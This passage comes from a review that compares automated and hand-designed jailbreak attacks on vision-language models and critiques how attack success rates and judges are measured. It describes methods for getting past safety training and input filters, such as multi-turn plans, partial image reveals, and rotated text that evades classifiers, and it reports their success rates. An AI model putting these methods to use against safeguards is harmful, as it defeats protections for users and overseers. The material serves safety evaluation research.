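| Improved instructions only | 68.7% |
| Trained weights only | 63.2% |
| Both | 82.0% |

Better instructions alone improved the attacker more than training alone did. Training added another 13.3 points when the instructions were already good. The two gains overlap, which suggests that instructions and training partly teach the attacker the same things. IDEATOR's result is consistent with this, because it reached 61.9% using the same untrained model with instructions that people had written. A developer who compares a trained attacker only with a badly instructed one will overestimate what training contributes.

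Comparing attacks on the same request also helped. The success rate fell from 82.0% to 76.8% when the team instead calculated advantages across the whole batch of requests.

### Conversations without training

Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), in *FERRET*, described a system from Meta that holds conversations but never changes the attacker's weights. The attacker is a model without the usual training to refuse. FERRET combines three kinds of search, which the team calls expansions:

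- Horizontal expansion looks for good opening messages. The attacker reads a description of the forbidden behaviour and a sample of its earlier openings, labelled as successes or failures, then writes a new one.
- Vertical expansion turns each opening into a conversation. The attacker reads the target's latest reply, picks a strategy and writes the next message, with or without an image.
- Meta expansion encourages the attacker to invent strategies beyond the seven it starts with, four for text and three for images.

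Mehrabi and colleagues compared FERRET with two earlier systems that some of them had helped to build. FLIRT learns from its past prompts but sends only a single message. GOAT holds a conversation but needs a goal to start from, and doesn't search for better openings. The researchers gave both earlier systems FERRET's image and text strategies, limited FERRET and GOAT to three turns, and ran 3,900 attacks per method on each target. They used LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to judge the attacks.

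| Target | FLIRT | GOAT | FERRET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Maverick | 12.8% | 18.1% | 21.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.8% | 13.8% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.1% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

These rates look low beside those of other attackers, partly because each conversation counts separately and the attacker doesn't retry until one succeeds. The gap between GOAT and FERRET suggests that searching for openings adds 1.5 to 3.6 points. The comparison includes no version without meta expansion, so the results don't show whether the invented strategies help.

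FERRET's advantage over FLIRT comes almost entirely from having more turns. When each was limited to one message against Llama Maverick, FERRET succeeded 13.7% of the time and FLIRT 12.8%. With three turns, FERRET's success rate rose to 21.7%.

But a three-turn conversation also uses three queries. As measured with LlamaGuard, 100 single messages produced about 14 failures, while 100 messages sent in conversations produced only about seven. On this measure, a developer who only wanted as many failures as possible would do better to keep sending new single messages.

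Human judgements reverse this result. Trained annotators reviewed 1,000 of the conversations with Llama Maverick and found violations in 27.4%, more than LlamaGuard had. They also reviewed 250 single-turn attacks from each system and counted only 6% of FERRET's and 4.8% of FLIRT's as successful. This is about nine violations per 100 messages for conversations and six for single messages. The single-turn sample is small, and only one person labelled each conversation. Still, whether extra turns are worthwhile seems to depend on whether humans or LlamaGuard judge the attacks. In the single-turn test, the annotators counted only three more successful attacks for FERRET than for FLIRT, which doesn't establish that either is better.

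The choice of past examples had a larger effect than the extra turns. When FERRET's attacker was given only successful openings, its success rate on Llama Maverick rose from 21.7% to 33.0%. When it was given only failures, the rate fell to 16.2%, below that of GOAT, which doesn't learn from past openings. This fits the evidence from IDEATOR that attackers learn little from failed attempts. An attacker that imitates only its successes may also repeat itself more, but the paper doesn't report a diversity score for that version.

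### Planning the whole conversation

Zhang and colleagues trained their attacker, MM-Plan, to plan a conversation around a picture that itself supplies the harmful content. Its planner is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM. It receives the picture and the harmful goal, and plans the whole conversation before it starts. The plan specifies a role to play, a cover story and the number of turns. For each turn, it includes a message and an instruction to crop, mask or blur part of the picture or leave it unchanged. A program then follows the plan exactly.

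MM-Plan can't react to a refusal halfway through a conversation. If the planner misidentifies an object and the target corrects it, the rest of the plan may make no sense. But because its training scores the conversation as a whole, MM-Plan can learn to write messages that only help later ones succeed. Opening messages rarely get a harmful answer, so an attacker that optimises each message separately is rarely rewarded for good ones.

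Planning in advance also reduces the computation needed for training. If an attacker tried four options at every turn of a five-turn conversation, it would create 4⁵ = 1,024 conversations, whereas four complete five-turn plans need only 20 messages. But practical turn-by-turn attackers don't explore every branch, so this comparison exaggerates the reduction.

GRPO compares four plans for each request, with the reward

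R = r_succ + r_prog − 0.1r_turn − 0.5r_goal

r_succ measures how well the final answer meets the harmful goal, and r_prog measures how much progress each turn made. The term r_turn is the share of the ten permitted turns that the plan used, and r_goal is 1 if the conversation drifted away from the goal entirely. A plan in an invalid format gets zero.

The 440 hand-collected cases described earlier form a dataset called VE-Safety. The team used 80 for training, 40 to tune the system and 320 for the final test. To check that the pictures were necessary, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the questions alone, then the questions with written descriptions of the pictures. Neither version got a harmful answer, but Claude may have refused, so this doesn't prove that the text lacked the necessary information. Three annotators also checked 100 cases and all agreed that 96 met the definition.

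The next table shows the share of the 320 test cases in which each attack succeeded. Crescendo is a published text-based attack that escalates a conversation turn by turn. All three attackers used the same small model, but only MM-Plan's copy was trained.

| Target | Untrained planner | Crescendo | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 18.1% | 21.9% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 34.7% | 45.0% | 65.0% |
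| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.5% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 9.4% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.9% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.1% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.7% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 15.9% | 43.8% |

The other baselines were FigStep, the image-shuffling method SI-Attack and the Safety Snowball Agent, which builds up a harmful context from several images. MM-Plan beat all three on every target. FigStep came closest on Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 24.4%.

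Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the attacks, including those on itself. On 400 conversations, it agreed with the consensus of human annotators 92.3% of the time on whether an answer was unsafe and 88.5% of the time on whether the answer gave usable help.

Without training, planning a conversation hardly helped against the strongest models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the untrained planner's success rate was 9.7%, barely above the rate for direct requests. Writing 16 plans and running the one with the highest score raised the rate only to 15.9%, so picking the best of many untrained plans did not make up for the lack of training. This test differs slightly from the one Liao and colleagues ran for VERA-V, because the target seems to have faced only the chosen plan.

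The reward had to distinguish between failures, as the GRPO formula suggests. Rewarding only complete success raised the attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 9.7% to only 10.3%. Giving partial credit raised it to 25.3%. The full reward, which added the progress score and the penalty for drifting, raised it to 46.3%.

Much of the benefit of training also depends on the image operations. Without them, MM-Plan's success rate fell by 27.5 points to about 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 18.4 points to about 36% on Qwen3-VL-8B. Crescendo, an existing turn-by-turn attack, reached 18% and 34% on the same targets without any training. What MM-Plan learned about persuasion therefore adds little by itself. Its advantage comes mainly from combining the conversation with what the target sees at each turn, for example by showing a picture one part at a time.

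By default, MM-Plan also writes its final question into an image, as FigStep does. Without this step, it still succeeded on 41.3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Spreading the request over several turns also makes it harder to filter. Llama Guard 3 Vision, which checks text and images before they reach the target, reduced the success rate of direct requests on Qwen3-VL-8B from 11.9% to 0.3%, but that of MM-Plan only from 54.4% to 49.4%.

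The results for MM-Plan still don't show how much of the benefit comes from multiple turns and how much from training. Separating the two would require results for the same attacker trained to send a single message, and for another trained to choose its messages turn by turn, but Zhang and colleagues report neither. VERA-V shows that training can help a great deal without any conversation, while FERRET shows a more modest gain from conversation without training. The two studies used different targets and ways of counting, so the sizes of those gains aren't directly comparable. The untrained planner's results suggest that a conversation helps little if the attacker can't use it effectively.

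### What training costs

MAMJ's reinforcement learning took about 12 hours on 48 H100 graphics processors and required 7,680 attacks on GPT-4o. Making the pictures accounted for almost 97% of the computation. Improving the instructions took seven runs of up to 156 attacks each, or about a seventh of the computation. That step alone raised success from 35.4% to 68.7%, so a developer with a limited budget should probably start with the instructions.

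Cui and colleagues calculate that MAMJ becomes cheaper than IDEATOR after about 8,900 requests, because it uses two rounds per request instead of three. The calculation assumes that both attackers use all their rounds even after succeeding. In practice, an attacker would usually stop at the first success, so the break-even point could be quite different.

MM-Plan is much cheaper. Training used eight A100 graphics processors, and the fees for attacking a commercial model such as GPT-5 came to about $30. That covered 3,200 conversations (ten passes through 80 training cases, with four plans per case) at roughly one cent each. Using 16 plans per case instead of four raised success by five or six points but took four times as many queries.

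A small open model may also be the only practical choice of attacker. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 to write the plans, it refused all 320 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused nearly every time. Doubling the size of MM-Plan's open planner to eight billion parameters raised its success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 46.3% to 47.5%, so a larger attacker isn't necessarily worth the extra computation.

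A developer may have to retrain the attacker when the target changes. A planner trained against Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 29.7% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5, three times the untrained rate but well below the 46.3% of one trained against Claude itself. The planner trained against Claude transferred better, reaching 50.6% on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 54.4% for the one trained against Qwen. If a developer can train only one attacker, the better-defended model looks like the better target to train it against.

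## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) sounds like the share of attacks that work. Most papers instead use it for the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it as

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some t ≤ K]

Here n is the number of requests, qᵢ is one request, yᵢₜ is the target's answer on attempt t, and K is the query budget. The judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A researcher can therefore change the rate by changing the unit, the budget, the judge or the set of requests, without changing the attacker or the target.

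### Requests or attempts

In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) placed each harmful request in up to five comic-strip templates and asked VLMs to finish the strip. They report both the success rate of each template and the share of requests for which at least one template worked. Against GPT-5.1, individual templates succeeded on 2.5% to 26% of 200 requests, with an average of 12.6%, and at least one template worked for 39% of requests. Against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best template succeeded on 78.5% of requests, and at least one template worked for 90.5%.

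Papers don't always make clear whether the rate counts attempts or requests. Li and colleagues' definition for TreeTeaming suggests attempts, but their category results suggest requests. SafeBench, the request set they used, has 50 requests in each of ten categories, and every category rate they report for it is an even percentage, as it would be if each request counted for 2%. The 87.6% on GPT-4o is therefore almost certainly 438 of 500 requests. Their results on another set, MM-SafetyBench, are harder to interpret because they include a rate of 99.9% for a category with 97 requests, where 96 successes would be 99.0% and 97 would be 100%. That figure must be an average over several runs or a count of something else.

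### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, five attempts will succeed at least once on 41% of requests, and fifty attempts on 99.5%. Even with a 1% chance per attempt, the 90 queries that PAIR allows would succeed at least once on about 60% of requests.

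Repeated attempts can produce a high success rate even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to the text model Llama 2-7B. With one answer per request, their AI judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at the default randomness setting of a popular program for running models, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal check by hand, the figure was about 42%.

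Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found something similar on the same model with 160 requests and a much higher randomness setting. Repeating each request 50 times without a jailbreak succeeded for 83% of the requests, while the best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported success rate of 88%. The two figures come from different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a comparison in which one method reached 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 answers per request to choose from and the second had one.

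Real attempts aren't independent, and one reason is that requests differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt succeeds 20% of the time on half of the requests and never on the other half. The average is still 10% per attempt, but five attempts succeed on only 34% of requests, and no number of attempts can succeed on more than 50%. IDEATOR's results against MiniGPT-4 are consistent with this. One attempt succeeded on 45% of requests, so seven independent attempts should have succeeded on 98.5%, but seven fresh starts succeeded on only 85%.

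Attempts also affect each other, since an attacker may learn from a refusal and do better next time. Allowing more attempts helps little if the attacker keeps repeating a failed idea.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses how average success grows with the number of attempts. For a single request with a fixed chance of success, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. But earlier experiments on multimodal models found that −log(ASR), averaged over many requests, shrinks only as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower. This can happen when many requests have a near-zero chance of success, because they make up most of the remaining failures.

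It also means that two settings with the same single-attempt rate can have very different success rates over many attempts. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, its single-attempt rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but its best-of-49 rate rose. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to a small value, which can be enough for at least one of 49 attempts to succeed.

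The single-attempt rate is closer to how often a single careless or malicious message would succeed, while the rate for a large budget is closer to how often a persistent attacker would. Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates at several budgets, which would let readers see both.

### When the judge is wrong

Li and colleagues checked their judges on 200 answers. Three annotators labelled each answer as harmful or safe, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance). Llama Guard 3, which judged the main results, agreed with the annotators' majority label on 91% of answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed on 94%. Using GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead changed TreeTeaming's attack success rate from 87.6% to 89.8% on GPT-4o, and from 61.6% to 61.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

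High agreement with human raters is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether a judge overcounts or undercounts successes. In *Reading Scene States* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the human majority on 46 of 50 answers from a VLM, but they gave a success rate of 72%, compared with 80% from the human labels. That gap is four answers, the same as the number of disagreements, so all four errors were missed successes.

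If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = d × α + f × (1 − α)

where d is the share of real successes it detects and f is the share of failures it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two models both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It reports 46% for one model and 60% for the other. This happens if it detects 76% of successes and flags 16% of failures on the first model, but detects 90% and flags 30% on the second.

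The most direct evidence on VLMs comes from Tan and colleagues, who had people label 2,869 answers from 20 models. Three automated judges also voted on each answer. For harmful requests, the majority vote wrongly flagged 10% of harmless answers and missed 18.3% of harmful ones. With those error rates, the formula gives a measured rate of 13.6% when the true rate is 5%, and 74.5% when the true rate is 90%. The judges would overstate any true rate below about 35% and understate any above it, which would make strong and weak models look more alike than they are.

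The judges did much worse on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. People found 45 harmful answers among 1,435 (3.1%), while the judges flagged 352 (24.5%). The judges' error rates imply that only about 26 of those flags were correct. The judges often reacted to sensitive words and missed some harmful answers that lacked such words. One missed answer encouraged people to join a dangerous online challenge.

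Studies of text answers show that some judges overcount successful attacks and others undercount them. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), a classifier trained to judge jailbreaks detected 97.4% of the successes in a set of 596 answers, but 16.5% of the answers it flagged were not successes. Three general language models used as judges detected between 6% and 65% of the successes. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same attacks on two target models.

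Published rates can be too low as well as too high. The automated judges in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of successful ones. They missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so equally successful attacks would look weaker in biology.

Accuracy can also make a judge look better than it is when successes are rare. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 330 answers that were not refusals, 73 of which people had labelled as successes. A judge that never flagged a success would have been 78% accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but more than a third of the answers it flagged as successes were failures. The best of the six, JADES, splits each request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged 3.9%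 of failures as successes.

Sometimes judges disagree because they define success differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. It succeeded on 96% of requests according to a program that only looks for phrases such as "I cannot", and on 2.7% according to a language model following a rubric called StrongREJECT. For one target, 31 of the 50 answers they checked simply translated the request back into English. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and scores any other answer as

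(s + c − 2) / 8

where s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5, so an answer with two middling ratings of 3 just fails.

Even this rubric doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. A specific and convincing answer can still be useless to someone who tries to follow it.

A judge's false positives inflate the success rate more when each request gets more attempts. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent, it will count 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if no attack has worked. A check on individual answers, like the one Li and colleagues ran, can't rule this out. They would also need people to read the answers that counted as successes after all the retries.

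In image attacks, the model may also misread the image and so miss what the attacker asked for. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) puts these answers in their own category. Its three judges all agreed on 84.3% of 3,975 runs. Of the disagreements, 35.4% were over whether the model had misunderstood or complied, and only 3.8% were over whether it had refused or complied. The paper gives uncertain cases the lower score and counts an attack on a request as successful if any of five answers complies, so the unit, attempt budget and judge behind its success rate are all clear.

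### Which requests count as harmful

SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench both mix requests about serious crimes with requests for ordinary advice. Legal, financial and health advice make up three of SafeBench's ten categories, or 150 of its 500 requests. MM-SafetyBench has 13 categories, and about a quarter of its 1,680 requests ask for the same three kinds of advice. It has 153 requests about political lobbying and 44 about malware, so an average over all its requests gives lobbying more than three times the weight of malware.

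The milder requests don't inflate every average. The table splits the published results for GPT-4o into advice and everything else. The category results for TreeTeaming come from Li and colleagues, and those for the other attacks come from Cui and colleagues.

| Attack | Request set | All requests | Three advice categories | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | 14.4% | 24.4% | 11.2% |
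| IDEATOR | MM-SafetyBench | 61.9% | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| MAMJ | MM-SafetyBench | 82.0% | 64.3% | 87.7% |
| TreeTeaming | SafeBench | 87.6% | 80.0% | 90.9% |

Requests for advice raise FigStep's average success rate and lower the averages of the other three attacks. FigStep never succeeded on illegal activity and succeeded on only 1.3% of fraud requests, but it reached 32.3% on financial advice. Its average of 14.4% is therefore a poor measure of serious harm. These FigStep figures may contain a copying error. The stronger attacks succeeded on most of the serious requests. They may have done worse on advice because the judges considered many of the answers harmless and so counted good answers as failures.

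Some supposedly harmful requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 text requests, which included a question about how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. They considered seven others borderline and two fine. The original study had reported a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and treated it as a safety failure.

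### Why 87.6% and 18.7% can both be right

TreeTeaming reports a success rate of 87.6% on GPT-4o, and FERRET, the conversational attacker from Meta, reports 18.7%. The two figures measure different things:

| | TreeTeaming | FERRET |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A harmful request | A conversation |
| Number of units | 500 | 3,900 |
| Attempts per unit | Up to 15 strategies, each with up to five revisions | One conversation of three turns |
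| Starting point | Fixed questions from SafeBench | Descriptions of forbidden behaviour, from which the attacker writes its own openings |
| Judge | Llama Guard 3, on the answer | LlamaGuard, on whether the conversation breaks a specific policy |

The difference in the number of attempts could alone explain the gap. Ten independent attempts that each succeed 18.7% of the time would produce at least one success 87.4% of the time, and TreeTeaming allows far more than ten. Real attempts aren't independent, so this doesn't show that the two attackers are equally good, but the published rates are no reason to prefer either.

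FERRET's attacker also has to find something harmful to ask for, whereas TreeTeaming takes each request from SafeBench. If FERRET's opening topic doesn't lead to a harmful request, the conversation counts as a failure. The judge may lower FERRET's rate further, because in Mehrabi and colleagues' tests on Llama Maverick, human annotators found violations more often than LlamaGuard did.

### Diversity and toxicity scores

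An attacker can reach a high success rate by repeating one trick, so many papers also report how varied the test cases are. Li and colleagues measure prompt variety as 1 minus the average Self-BLEU, a score for how many word sequences each prompt shares with the others. For images, they use 1 minus the average similarity between CLIP vectors. TreeTeaming scored 0.83 for text and 0.64 for images, compared with 0.88 and 0.50 for TRUST-VLM. FigStep always uses the same typed prompt, so it scored zero for text.

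Self-BLEU counts a paraphrase as new even if it asks for the same thing in the same way. The image score, like the one in OpenRT, can rise simply because the subjects differ. Mehrabi and colleagues join the text and image vectors and report one average distance, which at least covers both parts of a test case. By that measure, the most varied attacker on GPT-4o was FLIRT, at 0.266 against 0.254 for FERRET, although FLIRT had the lowest success rate of the three attackers tested. An attacker can evidently score well on diversity even when most of its attempts fail.

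All of these scores measure what the attacker sends, but a developer would rather know how many different weaknesses the successful attacks reveal. A thousand varied test cases might all exploit the same weakness, which a single fix would remove.

Input toxicity is the share of prompts or pictures that a classifier flags as unsafe before the target model answers. Researchers treat a low score as a sign that an attack is subtle. Li and colleagues report that Llama Guard 3 flagged 6.6% of TreeTeaming's text prompts and GPT-4o flagged 9.9% of its pictures. The corresponding figures for HADES, which uses openly harmful pictures, were 91.5% and 97.6%.

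A low score may only mean that the classifier couldn't read the attack. GPT-4o flagged 60.5% of FigStep's pictures but 15.8% of MML's, which are FigStep's pictures rotated or mirrored. The written request is the same, so the lower score reflects better concealment from that classifier. The measure also checks the picture and the prompt separately, so it can't show whether a filter that reads both together would catch an attack that splits its intent between them.

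### The age of the targets

Most of the success rates for closed models in this field come from tests on old models. TreeTeaming tested two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. Claude 3 Haiku, one of FERRET's targets, is older than both.

Newer models don't always resist attacks better, so there is no simple way to update an old success rate. Tan and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any comic template worked. By that measure, the success rate was 31.5% for GPT-5 and 39% for its successor, GPT-5.1. For Google's models, it fell only slightly, from 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90.5% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

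## Do automated attackers beat attacks designed by hand?

In published tests, the best automated attackers have a higher average success rate than any single hand-designed attack. But hand-designed attacks succeed more often on some models, and automated attackers usually get many more attempts.

Li and colleagues ran the broadest comparison for VLMs, testing seven hand-designed attacks and their own TreeTeaming on 12 target models, ten of them open. The table gives each attack's success rate on three of the models and its average over all 12.

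| Attack | What it does | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Writes the request into an image | 42.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 24.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Pairs a related picture with written words from the request | 30.7% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| HADES | Shows openly harmful pictures | 78.3% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 22.8% |
| CS-DJ | Distracts the target with many small pictures | 4.5% | 65.9% | 31.3% | 29.6% |
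| JOOD | Blends pictures into unfamiliar ones | 77.4% | 36.5% | 28.4% | 38.7% |
| SI-Attack | Shuffles pieces of the image and text | 12.9% | 68.6% | 47.2% | 18.2% |
| MML | Disguises a written request for the target to restore | 0.0% | 97.8% | 60.4% | 40.7% |
| TreeTeaming | Invents and refines its own strategies | 100.0% | 87.6% | 61.6% | 89.5% |

TreeTeaming's success rate averaged 89.48% and was the highest on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was GPT-4o, where MML beat it by about ten points. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TreeTeaming led MML by only 1.2 points, or six requests out of 500.

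### Different attacks suit different models

HADES and MML had almost opposite results. HADES succeeded on most requests against LLaVA-1.5 but almost never against GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because stronger models recognise openly harmful pictures and refuse. MML works only if the target can restore the disguised text, which LLaVA-1.5 can't do.

Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OmniSafeBench-MM*, found the same pattern when they tested 13 published attacks on a different set of requests. MML succeeded on 56.6% of requests with GPT-4o and 0.67% with LLaVA-1.5. The GPT-4o rate is well below 97.8%, partly because they count an attack as successful only if the answer is harmful, does what the request asked and gives a fair amount of detail.

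TreeTeaming avoids this problem because it can drop strategies that don't suit the target. But a developer using hand-designed attacks can also choose a different one for each model. Picking the most successful of the seven each time would give an average of 62.6%, compared with 40.7% for MML alone. That would close a little under half of the gap between MML and TreeTeaming.

A developer could also run all seven attacks and count a request as broken if any of them works. Li and colleagues don't report that figure, but their table allows a rough estimate. If the attacks failed independently of each other, together they would break about 73% of requests on Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 78% for TreeTeaming, and about 90% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 61.6% for TreeTeaming. The true totals are probably lower, because the attacks would often fail on the same requests. On Claude, however, MML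 alone comes within six requests of TreeTeaming, so TreeTeaming would stay ahead only if the other six attacks broke almost no requests that MML missed.

### How many attempts did each attack get?

Li and colleagues ran five of the hand-designed attacks (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, HADES, CS-DJ and MML) five times per test case, and counted a success if any answer was harmful. Each run repeats the same input, so the extra runs help only when the target's answers vary. SI-Attack and JOOD are hand-designed methods that include a small automated search. They try different versions of each test case, and SI-Attack could use up to 20 rounds.

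TreeTeaming seems to count a request as broken if any of its strategies works, which would allow about 75 attempts per request. The test procedure supports this reading, because the system ends a run by testing each strategy on all the requests that strategy hasn't yet covered. Individual strategies succeed around 40% of the time, so neither their average nor the best single one would be likely to reach 87.6%.

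FigStep and MML got only five attempts, fewer than TreeTeaming. TreeTeaming's extra attempts are also more useful, because each strategy tries something different and each refinement is based on the last failure. That is an advantage of automation, but the table doesn't show its effect separately from the effect of making more attempts.

### Problems with the baselines

The attacks weren't all tested on the same requests. TreeTeaming's rates are for the 500 requests in SafeBench, the set released with FigStep. The fixed attacks came with their own test cases. All 12 rates for MM-SafetyBench correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 1,680, the size of its request set, and 11 of the 12 rates for HADES fit its set of 750. The difference probably doesn't change the conclusion for MM-SafetyBench, because when Li and colleagues ran TreeTeaming on that set, it averaged 89.7% on GPT-4o, compared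 with 4.9% for the original images.

*Jailbreak Large Vision-Language Models Through Multi-Modal Linkage* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the MML attack and tested four ways of disguising the text. The rotation version succeeded on 97.8% of SafeBench requests with GPT-4o and 60.4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TreeTeaming's table has exactly the same two figures, although its main judge was Llama Guard 3 and the MML team mainly used GPT-4o-mini. Fresh tests would be unlikely to reproduce both numbers to the decimal, so Li and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the five runs per test case don't apply to these two results.

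TreeTeaming's lead also depends on which version of MML is the baseline. MML's mirror version reached 69.4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with TreeTeaming's 61.6%, so TreeTeaming would lead on 10 models instead of 11 against that version.

Results for the same hand-designed attack also vary a lot between papers. Li and colleagues report a 3.4% success rate for FigStep on GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues report 33% on the same 500 requests in their MML paper. The two teams used different judges and may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Even so, a tenfold gap in a baseline can change how much a new attack appears to improve on it.

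Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) reported an average success rate of 82.5% for *FigStep* on six open models, and recommended it as a convenient baseline for testing other models. Many papers still compare new attacks with it, although developers have had years to defend against it. Beating FigStep on a recent model is therefore weak evidence that an automated attacker is good.

### A comparison with equal query limits

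Zhao and colleagues compared two automated attackers, IDEATOR and their own HACA, with HADES and SI-Attack, allowing each up to ten queries per request. On GPT-5, both automated attackers succeeded much more often than HADES. SI-Attack succeeded on only 15.7% of requests, and FigStep on 5.7%.

HACA also needed fewer queries per request, averaging 1.9 compared with 3.8 for IDEATOR and 5.6 for HADES, so a larger query budget can't explain its lead here.

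This comparison leaves out MML, CS-DJ and JOOD. Including them might not have changed the winner. Jia and colleagues found that they succeeded only 15.3%, 9.7% and 4.9% of the time on GPT-5, though with different requests and a stricter definition of success. HACA recombines parts of published attacks, so its lead doesn't show that a program can generate better ideas than people.

### Do adaptive attacks also lead in OpenRT?

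Wang and colleagues made a second large comparison with OpenRT, the toolkit of 37 attack methods they released in January 2026. They tested 20 models, using the same judge and harmful requests for every attack. Ten VLMs faced both image and text attacks, while the other ten models faced only text attacks.

The average success rate across all attacks and models, including weak attacks, was 49.14%. This isn't comparable with TreeTeaming's 89.48%, which is the average for one attack. Averages for individual models ranged from 13.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 72.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

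The next table shows the two most successful attacks on the ten VLMs, followed by IDEATOR and the seven hand-designed attacks from TreeTeaming's comparison. EvoSynth and X-Teaming use only text. In X-Teaming, several AI agents plan a conversation.

| Attack | Type | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Average of ten VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | Adaptive, text | 99.0% | 100.0% | 74.0% | 97.3% |
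| X-Teaming | Adaptive, text | 75.5% | 86.5% | 47.5% | 84.7% |
| IDEATOR | Adaptive, image | 31.5% | 80.0% | 17.0% | 76.6% |
| MML | Hand-designed | 4.5% | 40.5% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| JOOD | Hand-designed | 65.0% | 56.0% | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| SI-Attack | Hand-designed | 3.0% | 37.0% | 14.0% | 45.3% |
| CS-DJ | Hand-designed | 15.0% | 35.0% | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| HADES | Hand-designed | 0.0% | 7.0% | 2.0% | 16.7% |
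| FigStep | Hand-designed | 2.0% | 7.5% | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Hand-designed | 1.5% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 11.3% |

Adaptive attacks lead on average, and Wang and colleagues conclude that fixed, template-based attacks are becoming less effective. This holds for FigStep, HADES and MM-SafetyBench's images, but MML and JOOD are still strong. IDEATOR and MML each beat the other on five of the ten VLMs. Choosing the better of MML and JOOD for each model would give an average of 80.8%, slightly above IDEATOR's 76.6%. OpenRT doesn't include TreeTeaming, HACA or the trained attackers, so its results can't show whether a stronger automated image attack would do better.

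An attack can adapt to its target and still do poorly. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 12.7% of the time on average across the ten VLMs, slightly less often than FigStep. It scored 0% on Llama-4-Scout, where even simple fixed templates often worked. Its developers had reported far higher rates, so the OpenRT version or its settings may have made it less effective.

More queries don't guarantee success either. Wang and colleagues didn't give every attack the same budget. Against GPT-5.2, GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates text prompts, made 9,705 calls and succeeded on 11% of requests, while AutoDAN, a similar evolutionary attack, made 9,406 calls and succeeded on 2%.

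Hand-designed attacks can also suddenly become much less effective. MML's success rate fell from 68% on GPT-5.1 to 4.5% on GPT-5.2. IDEATOR's fell less steeply, from 73% to 31.5%, while JOOD's rose slightly, from 62.5% to 65%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 against attacks that resemble MML, but Wang and colleagues don't test this. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only with MML would have concluded that it was very safe.

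Fixed test cases still expose many failures in less well-defended models. In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 16,320 test cases on 16 models, and the attack success rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for the open model GLM-4.6V.

### Reusing test cases and strategies

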